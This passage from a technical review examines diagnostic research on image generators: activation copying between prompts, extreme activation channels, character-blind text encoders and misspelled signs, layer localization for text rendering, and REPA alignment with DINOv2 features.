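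In their most interesting test, they started from the same noise with two different prompts and copied activations from the source image X^S into the target image X^T:

$$\tilde{X}^T = X^T \odot (1 - M) + X^S \odot M$$

The mask M selects certain channels, only at positions belonging to the source's main subject. Copying these activations could make a cat from one prompt appear in the scene from another. Copying is a better test than setting activations to zero because the network actually produced the copied values.

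But the method moves far more than a few channels. It worked best with 1,024 channels in every model except SANA1.5, where 512 worked best. In FLUX.1, 1,024 is a third of all channels, and moving any third could be enough to transfer a subject. Turri and colleagues tested this by moving 1,024 channels chosen in three ways, with the same kind of mask. They scored each result by multiplying its similarity to the source by its similarity to the target, both measured with DINOv2, so the score is high only if the picture keeps something of both.

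| Model | Largest channels | Smallest channels | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 20.1 | 18.6 | 14.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 19.2 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 19.1 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 18.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| SANA1.5 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 16.0 |

Only the Qwen-Image results clearly support the claim that the channels with the largest activations are special. For FLUX.2-klein and SANA1.5, choosing them over other channels made almost no difference to this score. The largest channels come out ahead slightly more often on other similarity measures, but mostly by small margins outside Qwen-Image.

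Removing the mask had a larger effect, lowering the FLUX.1-schnell score from 20.1 to 3.0 because the result became almost a copy of the source. The mask comes from the largest channels, so they help locate the subject even in models where other channels transfer it nearly as well.

The researchers also transferred subjects from photographs and compared the results with those of TokenVerse, an existing method. For all five generators, annotators preferred the new method for both faithfulness to the subject (57 to 92 percent of judgments) and agreement with the prompt (60 to 71 percent). However, the new method scored lower than TokenVerse on an automatic measure of prompt agreement for every generator, with 75.3 compared to 82.5 on FLUX.1-dev, for example.

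### When is a large activation a fault?

Suppressing extreme values did no harm in Kaleido but ruined textures in SD3. The two experiments differed in both the values they suppressed and when they did so. Kaleido's extremes reached the thousands and appeared in a few tokens, while SD3's were around 150 and appeared in one channel of every token. Kaleido was trained with the register from the start, so all its weights could adapt. SD3 was changed only after training, when its later layers already relied on a large value in channel 810. The damage shows that SD3 depends on this channel, but not that every good generator needs one like it.

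The two accounts of the channels are closer to conflicting, because Gan and colleagues found little effect on content and Turri and colleagues found a large one. But Gan and colleagues changed one or two channels after a single block, while Turri and colleagues changed larger sets at many or all layers. One channel that barely responds to the prompt may affect mostly texture even if a thousand channels together determine the subject. Both groups used FLUX.1-dev, so an experiment could compare the two methods directly by changing the same two channels, first in one block and then in all of them.

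Treating extreme activations as a fault was justified in Kaleido because they caused numerical overflow. Their size alone would not have been enough evidence. Deleting channel 810 from SD3 because its activations are extreme would damage the images, though prompt-matching scores would hardly change. A successful repair does not prove the diagnosis either, since registers improved pixel-based generators that had no outlier tokens.

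Researchers would have to train two otherwise identical generators, one of which keeps activations moderate in every channel, to find out whether large activations are necessary or just common in current designs. Bill and colleagues' magnitude-preserving transformers are a possible starting point, but their images of hair and texture were too poor to learn much from them.

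## Misspelled words in images and text encoders that do not know letters

In 2022, a text-to-image model could generate a convincing street sign and still misspell the word on it. Much of the spelling problem starts in the text encoder, the language model that turns a prompt into vectors for the generator to use. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) tested how well several text encoders could spell. They then trained image generators that differed only in their encoder, to see whether the encoders' poor spelling caused the misspellings in images.

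### How a prompt loses its letters

Most text encoders split a prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word usually gets one token, and a rare word gets several. Each token has a number, which the encoder uses to look up a vector in a table. If "stomach" were token 9,000, the encoder would start from the 9,000th vector, and it couldn't tell from the number that the word has seven letters or begins with an s. Liu and colleagues call such encoders character-blind. All the well-known generators of the time used one, including Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen.

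A text encoder that doesn't receive letters may still have information about spelling. Web text contains pronunciation guides, typos and words with dashes between their letters, so a language model can pick up some spelling indirectly. The generator could also learn from captioned photographs of signs which shapes go with which token, although it would have to learn this separately for every token.

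### A spelling test for text encoders

Liu and colleagues built a test called WikiSpell, in which a language model receives a word from Wiktionary and has to output its letters with spaces between them. They froze the encoder, trained the rest of the model on 10,000 words, and tested it on others, so the test works as a probe of the encoder's vectors.

They compared T5, whose largest version supplies Imagen's encoder, with ByT5, a related model that reads text as bytes, which in English means one letter at a time. They also tested PaLM, a much larger character-blind language model, but gave it 20 examples in its prompt instead of training it. The table shows the percentage of English words that each model spelled correctly.

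| Word frequency | T5 Base | T5-XXL | ByT5 Base | PaLM, 8 billion weights | PaLM, 62 billion | PaLM, 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common 1% | 14 | 66 | 97 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
| 1–10% | 29 | 69 | 97 | 62 | 98 | 99 |
| 10–20% | 35 | 73 | 96 | 70 | 97 | 99 |
| 20–30% | 32 | 68 | 96 | 71 | 97 | 99 |
| Rarest 50% | 29 | 65 | 97 | 69 | 97 | 99 |

T5-XXL misspelled a third of the most common words, and T5 Base did worse on those than on rare ones. Language models usually do better on common words, but tokenization explains the difference. T5 encodes 87 percent of the most common words as single tokens, which hides their letters from the model. It splits rarer words into several shorter pieces, some of which also occur in the training words.

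The researchers then trained all of T5-XXL's weights, including the encoder's. Accuracy rose from 65 to 90 percent on the rarest words, but only from 66 to 68 percent on the most common ones. If the model had already held the spelling of common words in a form that was hard to read, this training should have helped more. Training cannot supply the missing letters of a test word that has its own token, because that word never appears in the training set.

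Larger models spelled much better. PaLM spelled English almost perfectly with 62 billion parameters, although even the 540-billion-parameter version spelled only 63 percent of Thai words correctly. ByT5 Base, with 300 million parameters, correctly spelled at least 96 percent of English words in every frequency group.

### Giving the generator the letters

Liu and colleagues trained five image generators on the same images for 500,000 steps each. All five were based on the first stage of Imagen, which makes 64 × 64 pixel images. Two used T5 text encoders and two used ByT5. The fifth, called Concat, used T5-XXL and added the output of a small ByT5 encoder, which made the text encoder only 4.8 percent larger.

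Each generator drew four signs for each of 500 words. Optical character recognition (OCR) software read the signs, and a sign counted as correct only if the whole word was right. The researchers report that accuracy improved from 75 to 94 percent on common words and from 47 to 83 percent on rare ones. The 75 and 47 percent figures probably belong to a version of Imagen that had trained more than six times as long, because the gap to the matched T5 generators was larger, at more than 25 points on the most common words and more than 30 on the rarest.

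The real gap may be even larger. When the researchers checked a sample of signs that the software had marked as wrong, 34 percent of those from the largest ByT5 generator were correct, compared with 9 percent for T5-XXL. They checked only 32 signs per generator, so the percentages are rough.

### Did the missing letters cause the errors?

Comparing the T5 and ByT5 generators supports the claim that a text encoder's poor spelling causes misspelled words in images, because the two generators were trained on the same images for the same time and differed only in the encoder. The spelling test alone could not have shown this, since an encoder may be bad at spelling while the generator misspells words for some other reason, such as difficulty drawing small shapes.

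Besides access to letters, the encoders differ in training languages, size and the number of vectors they give the generator. ByT5 learned from over 100 languages and T5 mainly from English, which should have put ByT5 at a disadvantage on English signs. The largest ByT5 encoder is about twice the size of T5-XXL's, but a ByT5 encoder 43 percent smaller than T5-XXL's still gave much better spelling. The ByT5 generators received up to 256 vectors per prompt and the T5 generators only 64. Registers improve some generators just by adding tokens, so a small character-blind encoder added to T5-XXL would have been a useful comparison for Concat.

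The kinds of error make extra tokens an unlikely explanation. Only the T5 generators made mistakes based on a word's meaning or sound, like "accomidate" for "accommodate". On 23 irregular verbs, they wrongly added "-ed" in 11 percent of images, as in "fighted". The generators with a character-aware encoder never did this. Dropped, repeated, merged and badly shaped letters occurred with every encoder.

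Repeated attempts at the same word also suggest that the T5 generators lack information about its spelling. A generator that has the right letters but draws them clumsily should get a word right some of the time, whereas one without them may fail every time. The T5 generators got at least 10 percent of the most common words wrong in all four images, which never happened with the ByT5 generators. In another test, the T5-XXL generator never wrote "exquisite" correctly in 100 images.

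Access to letters was not enough either. The largest ByT5 generator drew recognizable scenes from prompts in 11 languages besides English, but it couldn't write in non-Latin scripts. Prompted for a sign with the Russian word for dog, *sobaka*, it wrote "sopaaka" in Latin letters. Its training data presumably included too few pictures of Cyrillic text for it to learn the letter shapes.

### The cost of reading only characters

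Using ByT5 alone made the generators worse at following ordinary prompts. Twenty-five raters compared images for 200 prompts, most of them for images without text. They found the image quality similar, but on 60 percent of the prompts they thought T5-XXL's images matched the prompt better. The ByT5 generators more often left out an object or gave it its usual color instead of the requested one, such as making a banana yellow when the prompt specified red.

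Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons but tested neither. ByT5 was trained on roughly 70 times less English than T5, and the researchers used the same guidance strength for every generator, although ByT5 may need a higher one.

Concat closed the gap to within the margin of error and kept most of the gain in spelling. On 175 harder prompts written with a graphic designer, raters also preferred it to T5-XXL for image quality, agreement with the prompt and accuracy of the text. The comparison relies on these ratings and on OCR. Liu and colleagues do not report FID, the usual quality score, so Concat's effect on it is unknown.

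Adding an encoder is an architectural fix, but inspection helped diagnose the problem. The misspellings were visible and the tokenizer's design was public, but the spelling test measured how much information the encoder had lost, and where. *Glyph-ByT5* (2024) extended this fix by training a ByT5 encoder on about a million pairs of text and pictures of that text, so that its vectors would also reflect what the letters look like.

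### Three layers out of seventy

Even with a good text encoder, the generator still has to put the right letters in the image. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where a generator takes in the word it is supposed to write. They studied the attention layers that connect the prompt to the image, where each text token supplies a key and a value. The value is the information the token contributes.

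Their method, activation patching, has three steps:

1. Run the generator on a prompt such as *a sign that says "BOYS"* and store the text tokens' keys and values at every layer.
2. Run it again on the same prompt with "GIRLS", but replace the keys and values in one layer with the stored ones.
3. Use OCR to check which word appears on the sign, and measure how much the rest of the picture has changed.

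The score for the word is the F1 score, which combines the share P of the characters in the picture that belong to the word and the share R of the word's characters that appear in the picture:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In SDXL, three of 70 layers stood out, with 0.61 percent of the model's weights. In Stable Diffusion 3 it was one layer of 24, and in another model, DeepFloyd IF, one of 22. Staniszewski and colleagues then patched different numbers of SDXL's layers at once:

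| Layers patched | F1 for the new word | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 70 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Unrelated words share some letters, so the score is 0.19 even with no patching. Patching three layers raises it by 0.13, out of a possible 0.15, and changes the picture much less than patching all 70. The three layers are also fairly specific to text. When the stored prompt described a different scene as well as a different word, the new word appeared but the scene stayed close to the original.

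The low maximum of 0.34 reflects how seldom SDXL writes any word correctly. The method locates where information about the word enters the image computation, but not where the network draws the letters, which could involve many other layers.

The claim that a single layer is responsible is too strong for Stable Diffusion 3, where other layers probably pass on some of the word too. Patching that layer gave an F1 of up to 0.68 on simple signs. A modified version of an older editing method that isn't limited to one layer reached 0.90, but it altered the picture more. Removing a word was easier than writing a new one. When the prompt contained an offensive word, patching a harmless one into the single layer reduced the F1 for the offensive word to 0.32, almost as low as the 0.30 from changing the whole prompt.

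### Fine-tuning only the text layers

Staniszewski and colleagues used the result to improve SDXL's spelling. They fine-tuned only the three text layers with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They trained on 74,285 images containing text. As a baseline, they applied LoRA to all 70 cross-attention layers, using the same images.

The baseline, which trained all 70 layers, improved faster at first, but after about 20 passes through the data its recall fell sharply and its images stopped matching their prompts. Recall here compares the new images with SDXL's own images before fine-tuning, so it measures how much of the original variety survived. The version with three trained layers kept improving and ended with better text and little loss of variety. Even when trained on 200,000 images, the baseline produced worse text than the three-layer version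 trained on 20,000.

Training fewer layers often reduces overfitting, whichever layers they are, so the researchers also trained other sets of three adjacent layers. These did much worse than the text layers, and some made SDXL's spelling worse than it was before training. This control matters more than the comparison with all 70 layers because it shows that the choice of layers made a difference.

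The baseline may have been unusually weak. Every training caption had the form *An image with text saying "..."* and didn't describe the rest of the scene, so training all the layers could have taught the generator to ignore everything in a prompt except the quoted words. Full captions might have prevented the collapse.

The gains were also modest. When the researchers used the fine-tuned model to replace words in pictures, F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for simple signs and from 0.32 to 0.33 for more complex scenes. They fine-tuned only SDXL, which spelled worst of their three models, so it is unclear whether a better model would benefit.

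### Text in images in 2026

Current models usually spell short English text correctly. *DEsignBench* (2023) found that DALL-E 3 was already impressive at text but still struggled with whole documents. CVTG-2K, now a common test, has 2,000 prompts for posters, advertisements and other images with two to five separate pieces of text. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), an April survey, puts leading models at 83 to 87 percent of words correct. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) lists a newer model, SenseNova-U1.5, at 94.80, and at 98.80 on a test of longer passages.

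Errors become more common as the amount of text grows. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), word accuracy falls from 89.2 percent with two pieces of text to 85.7 percent with five. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that results also depend on script, font size and layout.

Some models now put more text in images than the prompt requests. On *WeGenBench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 produced 82 percent of the requested characters, but only 43 percent of the characters in its images belonged to the requested text. The figures for OpenAI's GPT Image 2 were 85 and 52 percent. Some of the extra text may be plausible small print, which is a different fault from misspelling.

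Character-aware encoders don't explain most of this progress. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Routing in Visual Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still recommends ByT5 over T5 for text. But according to *NanoFLUX* (2026), FLUX.1 uses T5-XXL and a small CLIP encoder. T5-XXL is the same character-blind encoder that did badly in 2022, yet Staniszewski and colleagues count FLUX.1 among the models with high-quality text. Spelling is evidently harder to learn when the encoder doesn't know the letters in a word, but other improvements can make up for this.

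Developers who explain their results mostly credit training data. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes three kinds of synthetic training image: text alone, text within a scene, and complex layouts. *SeFi-Image* (2026) attributes earlier failures to too little data and inaccurate captions. Its model trains first on computer-rendered text, whose captions match the text exactly, and then on natural images. *InternVL-U* (2026) also creates training examples by printing text onto photographs and plain backgrounds. This emphasis on data fits the failure with Cyrillic, since a generator needs letters in its training images to learn to draw them.

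Larger language models may also contribute. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* reports that FLUX.2 takes its text vectors from a model with 24 billion weights. That size is between those of the PaLM versions that spelled English moderately well and almost perfectly, though nobody seems to have given FLUX.2's encoder the same spelling test. Language models can also help outside the encoder. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, where language-model agents assist the image generator, replacing Nemotron agents with GPT-6 raised the CVTG-2K score from 89.63 to 92.53.

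Other systems do not rely on the text encoder for spelling. *GlyphPrinter* (2026) gives the generator the position of each piece of text and a rendered picture of it. *FreeText* (2026) reads the position from the generator's attention maps and needs no additional training.

Scale seems to affect spelling less than might be expected. HiDream-O1-Image-Pro, with more than 200 billion weights, scores 92.22 on CVTG-2K, while LLaDA-Image scores 87.50 with 6 billion. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* lists the sizes of GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro as undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell how much scale contributes to how well they spell.

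## Closing the gap between a diffusion model's features and a vision encoder's

In *Representation Alignment for Generation*, Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of diffusion transformers with those of DINOv2, a vision encoder, and concluded that the generators were slow to learn good descriptions of images. Their method, REPA, adds a term to the training objective that pulls the generator's features toward DINOv2's. The generator doesn't need DINOv2 after training. REPA greatly shortened training, but later experiments cast doubt on their explanation of why it works.

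### Measuring the gap

Yu and colleagues mainly examined SiT-XL, a 28-layer diffusion transformer, after seven million training steps on ImageNet. The model generates an image of a requested class, such as a macaw, by denoising a compressed image that it divides into 256 tokens.

Their first measurement was linear probing. They averaged a layer's activations over all of an image's tokens and trained a probe, here a weighted sum, to predict which of 1,000 classes the image belonged to.

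Accuracy rose until layer 20 and then fell quickly, and even its peak was well below DINOv2's. Yu and colleagues suggest that the last layers must lose some of this information to produce fine detail. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.5 percent accuracy for a DINOv2 encoder and about 8 percent for the kind of compressed image that SiT works on. The generator therefore has to build almost all of this information itself.

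The second measurement, CKNNA, tests whether two networks consider the same images similar. For images i and j, let a_ij be the inner product of their features in one network, minus the average inner product of image i with all the images. This measures how much more similar j is to i than an average image is. Let b_ij be the same quantity in the other network. For n images, the calculation starts with

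$$\mathrm{Align}(a,b) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, b_{ij}$$

The factor m_ij is 1 if j is among the ten nearest neighbors of i in both networks, and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the square root of Align(a,a) × Align(b,b) gives a score of 1 for identical networks. If a husky's nearest neighbors are other dogs in DINOv2 but snowy landscapes in the generator, few pairs count and the score is low.

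On 10,000 images, SiT's features were more similar to DINOv2's than MAE's were, but less similar than MoCo v3's. MAE and MoCo v3 are both encoders, and MAE learns by filling in hidden patches. Larger generators and longer training raised SiT's score, but it was still below MoCo v3's after seven million steps. DiT, an older diffusion transformer, also lagged far behind DINOv2 on both measures.

The probe averages over all positions, and CKNNA compares whole images with one another, so neither measures how a network arranges information within an image. CKNNA also considers only close neighbors, whereas *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that different models share structure at larger scales too.

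### The extra loss

During training, the generator receives a noisy version of a photograph. REPA gives DINOv2 the clean photograph and rewards the generator if its early layers can predict DINOv2's features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{denoise} - \lambda\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{sim}\big(y^{[n]},\, g(h_t^{[n]})\big)\right]$$

Here y^[n] is DINOv2's feature vector for patch n, h_t^[n] is the generator's activation vector for the same patch at noise level t, and sim is cosine similarity. The two vectors can have different lengths, so a small MLP called g converts one to the other. The weight λ is usually 0.5. If the average similarity is 0.6, the second term lowers the loss by 0.3.

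REPA changes the training objective but not the generator's architecture. After training, the user discards g and DINOv2, leaving a network with the same layers and speed as an ordinary SiT.

### Scores at matched steps

All the generators in this table trained for 400,000 steps, and none used guidance:

| Generator | Weights | FID without alignment | FID with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-L | 458 million | 23.3 | 15.6 |
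| DiT-XL | 675 million | 19.5 | 12.3 |
| SiT-B | 130 million | 33.0 | 24.4 |
| SiT-L | 458 million | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| SiT-XL | 675 million | 17.2 | 7.9 |

The improvement grows with model size, from 26 percent for SiT-B to 54 percent for SiT-XL. Some of it might come from the metric, since FID also relies on a recognition network's features, but the metric is unlikely to explain all of a difference this large.

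Without alignment, SiT-XL needed seven million steps to reach 8.3, so Yu and colleagues describe REPA as more than 17.5 times faster. That figure is based on steps and excludes the compute used to train DINOv2 and run it on the photographs. Training DINOv2 takes much more compute than running it, but someone who can download the model doesn't need to train it.

Alignment improved image quality as well as training speed, with the aligned SiT-XL reaching an FID of 5.9 after four million steps. With standard guidance, alignment lowered FID from 2.06 to 1.80. Yu and colleagues' best result, 1.42, also restricts guidance to part of the denoising process. They don't report the unaligned SiT's score with the same restriction, so the drop from 2.06 can't be attributed to REPA alone. In a small text-to-image model, alignment lowered FID from 6.05 to 4.73.

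### Which layer to align

Yu and colleagues aligned different layers of SiT-L with DINOv2 and then probed the aligned layer:

| Aligned layer | Probe accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.2% | 10.3 |
| 8 | 68.1% | 10.0 |
| 10 | 68.6% | 10.5 |
| 12 | 69.4% | 11.2 |
| 14 | 70.0% | 11.6 |
| 16 | 71.1% | 12.1 |

Aligning layers beyond layer 8 kept improving recognition but made the images worse. The comparison isn't perfect, since each accuracy comes from a different layer, but it is an early sign that better recognition alone doesn't produce better images. Yu and colleagues suspect that aligning an early layer leaves the later ones free to work on fine detail. The choice of layer matters less than the alignment itself, because aligning even layer 16 gave a far better FID than the unaligned model's 18.8. *U-REPA* (2025) found that the best layer to align is closer to the middle in U-Nets, which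 have shortcuts between distant layers.

### Recognition or spatial structure?

In the original experiments, the encoders that gave the best FIDs also tended to produce generators whose features were better for recognition. Yu and colleagues took this as support for their diagnosis. But they tested only a handful of encoders, and the three sizes of DINOv2 gave almost the same FID (9.7, 10.0 and 9.8).

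Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, repeated the comparison with 27 encoders and found that the correlation between an encoder's recognition accuracy and the generator's FID was only 0.26 in absolute value. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Yu and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of the generators after alignment rather than that of the encoders.

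Singh and colleagues proposed that what matters is spatial structure, the pattern of similarities between patches of the same image. Their simplest measure takes the average cosine similarity of nearby patches and subtracts that of distant ones:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(x_a, x_b) \mid d(a,b) < r\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(x_a, x_b) \mid d(a,b) \ge r\big]$$

Here x_a and x_b are the features of two patches, d is the distance between them on the grid, and r is half the grid's height. If nearby patches have an average similarity of 0.6 and distant ones 0.2, LDS is 0.4. LDS and three similar measures had correlations with FID of about 0.85 to 0.89 in absolute value. Based on the squared correlations, recognition can account for 7 percent of the variation in FID and spatial structure for more than 70 percent.

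The individual cases are striking too. These results are for SiT-XL after 100,000 steps:

| Encoder used as the target | Encoder's recognition accuracy | Generator's FID |
|---|---|---|
| PE-Core-G | 82.8% | 32.3 |
| WebSSL-1B | 76.0% | 26.1 |
| PE-Spatial-B | 53.1% | 21.0 |
| DINOv2 | 70.7% | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 with a whole-image summary added | 78.5% | 25.4 |

PE-Spatial-B, a small model derived from PE-Core-G and tuned for spatial tasks, is much worse than PE-Core-G at recognition but a much better target. SAM2, a segmentation model with an accuracy of only about 24 percent, was also a better target than PE-Core-G.

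The last row reports an experiment in which Singh and colleagues altered the features of an existing encoder, DINOv2. DINOv2 produces one extra token that summarizes the whole image, and they added half of that token to every patch's features. This made the patch features more useful for recognition but also more alike. Suppose the feature vectors of two unrelated patches and the summary vector all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Adding half the summary to each patch raises the patches' cosine similarity from 0 to 0.2. The generator can then score fairly well by predicting the shared part everywhere, so telling the patches apart improves its score less.

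They also tried the reverse with iREPA, their version of REPA, which subtracts 60 to 80 percent of the average token from every patch before alignment and rescales the result. iREPA also replaces the MLP with a convolution, which combines each patch with its neighbors.

| Target | Steps | FID with REPA | FID with iREPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 100,000 | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| DINOv2 | 400,000 | 7.76 | 7.52 |
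| PE-Core-G | 100,000 | 32.3 | 18.1 |
| PE-Core-G | 400,000 | 10.4 | 7.78 |

These changes removed nearly all of PE-Core-G's disadvantage. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the encoder stays the same. It is also directly relevant to the original diagnosis, because this kind of linear probe takes the average token as its input, and shrinking that token improved the images.

However, the choice of target matters mostly early in training. By 400,000 steps, iREPA improved on REPA with DINOv2 by only 0.24, and even plain REPA with PE-Core-G scored far better than the 17.2 that Yu and colleagues report without alignment. Spatial structure explains which encoders help most, but perhaps not all of the benefit they share.

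### When alignment stops helping

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, found that switching off REPA after 400,000 steps gave a better FID than leaving it on, but switching it off after 100,000 steps gave a worse one. They argue that an encoder trained for recognition discards fine detail that a generator eventually has to learn, so REPA's extra loss starts to hinder training.

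As evidence, they compared the gradients of the alignment and denoising parts of the objective. A positive cosine means that the two parts push the weights in similar directions, and a negative one means that they conflict. At low noise levels, the cosine started positive, approached zero between 200,000 and 400,000 steps, and later became negative.

The trend fits their explanation, but the numbers are small. After 100,000 steps, the cosine was at most 0.07 at the noise levels they list, an angle of at least 86 degrees. Two random directions in a layer with millions of weights would be even closer to perpendicular, so there probably was some agreement. But saying that the two objectives first agree and then conflict would exaggerate the trend.

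Wang and colleagues also gave DINOv2 blurred photographs, and REPA kept almost all of its early benefit, so the generator evidently doesn't need fine detail from the encoder. They conclude that the generator receives mainly global meaning. But a blurred photograph also shows where things are, so the test can't separate meaning from layout.

Another of their experiments comes closer to doing so. Instead of DINOv2's features, they had the generator imitate its attention maps, which record how much each patch draws on every other patch. The table gives FIDs for SiT-XL, where 100 passes through ImageNet are about 500,000 steps:

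| What the generator imitates | After 40 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3 | 14.8 |
| Features (REPA) | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Attention maps | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Both | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Both, stopping after 50 passes | | 5.3 |

After 100 passes, imitating DINOv2's attention maps alone gave 86 percent of the improvement that imitating its features gave. The maps encode relations between patches, not the features themselves, so this result supports Singh and colleagues' explanation. It isn't decisive, because imitating the maps also made the generator's features more similar to DINOv2's.

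How strongly the last row supports stopping early depends on when the generators are compared. After 400,000 steps, the generator that was still imitating both had an FID of 5.5, while the one that had stopped scored 7.3. By 500,000 steps the order had reversed, with scores of 8.1 and 5.3. Wang and colleagues observed oscillations in training, and swings this large make a comparison at one point unreliable. The results from longer training are more convincing. With guidance, their method reached 1.42 after 500 passes, the same score REPA reached after 800.

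Yu and colleagues' generator also kept improving with alignment on, from 7.9 at 400,000 steps to 6.4 at one million and 5.9 at four million. Alignment probably has most of its effect early and may slow later progress. *Scaffold Then Internalize* (2026) applies the same idea more directly. It temporarily feeds the encoder's features into the generator's computation, and the generator gradually learns to work without them.

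### Does the encoder supply outside knowledge?

DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, about a hundred times as many as ImageNet contains. REPA might therefore work by passing on knowledge of pictures that the generator has never seen. Yu and colleagues' comparison of encoders suggests that this is a minor part of the explanation. The results are for SiT-L after 400,000 steps:

| Encoder | Training images | FID |
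|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.8 |
| MAE | ImageNet only | 12.5 |
| DINO | ImageNet only | 11.9 |
| MoCo v3 | ImageNet only | 11.9 |
| I-JEPA | ImageNet only | 11.6 |
| CLIP | 400 million with captions | 11.0 |
| SigLIP | 4 billion with captions | 10.2 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million, including ImageNet | 10.0 |

The four encoders trained only on ImageNet, the same photographs the generator had seen, gave 72 to 82 percent of DINOv2's improvement. DINOv2's extra training images can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the improvement, and some of that quarter may come from its better training method. Singh and colleagues even obtained gains with SIFT and HOG, two older hand-designed descriptors that contain no learned knowledge, although the best encoders worked better.

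The target features can also come from the generator itself. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *No Other Representation Component Is Needed*, observed that a diffusion transformer's features generally improve toward the later layers and at lower noise levels. They therefore trained an early layer to predict a later layer's features for a less noisy version of the same image. The later layer belongs to a copy of the model that uses a slowly updated average of the generator's weights, which keeps the target stable.

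After 400,000 steps, this lowered SiT-B's FID from 33.0 to 29.1, slightly less than half of REPA's improvement. The method came closer to REPA with SiT-XL and longer training, reaching an FID of 1.58 with guidance after 800 passes through the data, compared with REPA's 1.42. Jiang and colleagues found that REPA's progress leveled off after about 200 passes, while their method kept improving the generator, perhaps because its target improves along with the generator.

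One of their controls shows that the target features still have to be better than the generator's own. When they aligned layer 3 with layer 3 of the averaged copy, FID rose to 37.1, worse than with no alignment. The later layers that were best for recognition also made the best targets, which supports the original explanation. But layers of the same network can also differ in spatial structure, which they didn't measure.

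An outside encoder thus speeds up training but is not essential. It mostly supplies the result of a different kind of training, which produces well-organized features sooner than denoising does.

### Generating in the encoder's own feature space

A generator that benefits from imitating an encoder's features could also generate them directly. Zheng and colleagues kept DINOv2 frozen and trained a decoder to turn its features back into pixels. The diffusion transformer then removes noise from these features instead of from a conventional compressed image. Two groups disagreed on whether registers help in this setting.

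Images reconstructed from DINOv2's features had an FID of 0.49, better than the 0.62 of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, even though researchers had widely assumed that recognition encoders lose too much detail for reconstruction. DINOv2 represents a 256 × 256 image as 256 tokens of 768 numbers each. That makes 196,608 numbers, the same as the number of red, green and blue values in the image, while Stable Diffusion's compressed version has only 4,096.

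A standard diffusion transformer performed poorly on these features. The XL model had an FID of 23.08, compared with 7.13 on ordinary compressed images, and the small model had an FID of 215.76. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues trained a small generator on a single image. It couldn't reproduce the image when its layers were narrower than the encoder's tokens. Doubling the number of layers didn't help, but widening them to 768 dimensions did.

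The reason is that diffusion adds independent noise to all n numbers in a token. A network of width d that is smaller than n can't carry all of that noise through its layers, so it can't predict it. Zheng and colleagues proved that for a single image the average error is then at least

$$\frac{n-d}{n}$$

The formula's predictions are unusually exact for a diagnosis of an image generator. It predicts an error of 0.5 for a width of 384 and tokens of size 768, and 0.25 for a width of 768 and tokens of size 1,024. The measured errors were 0.52 and 0.27.

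They therefore added a wide but shallow final section to the network. They also adjusted the noise schedule and trained the decoder to tolerate small errors. The resulting generator had an FID of 1.51 without guidance and 1.13 with it, compared with REPA's best scores of 5.9 and 1.42. The generators differ in much more than the features they use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of DINOv2's features.

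*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that REPA's alignment loss complements representation autoencoders, even when the same encoder supplies both the features to generate and the target for the middle layers. Many researchers had assumed the loss would be redundant here, and Zheng and colleagues did not need it. The paper attributes the benefit to REPA improving the spatial structure of the generator's features. This counts against the idea that the generator merely lacked access to good features, although it still has to recover them from noise.

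### A useful fix with a partly wrong explanation

With REPA, the probe's accuracy in SiT-XL's aligned layer rose to 70.3 percent after 400,000 steps, agreement with DINOv2 increased, and the images improved, as the diagnosis predicted. But the loss trains the generator to match DINOv2 in every respect, so we can't tell from the better FID which similarities improved the images.

The broad diagnosis that early layers learn useful features slowly from denoising alone, and that a more direct target speeds them up, has held up well. The narrower claim that the generators lacked the semantic information measured by recognition tests now looks partly wrong. SiT has no obvious need to recognize a macaw in order to draw one, since the user specifies the subject, but it does need to work out which noisy patches belong to the bird and which to the branch. Singh and colleagues found that unaligned generators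 also lag behind DINOv2 in spatial structure and that REPA narrows this gap too, so a researcher who had measured only spatial structure would have proposed much the same fix.

A simple way to test the two accounts against each other is to shuffle DINOv2's patch features among the positions in each image. This would destroy the spatial structure but leave the features' average unchanged, along with the accuracy of a probe that reads only the average. If alignment with the shuffled features still helped, recognition would matter more than Singh and colleagues think.

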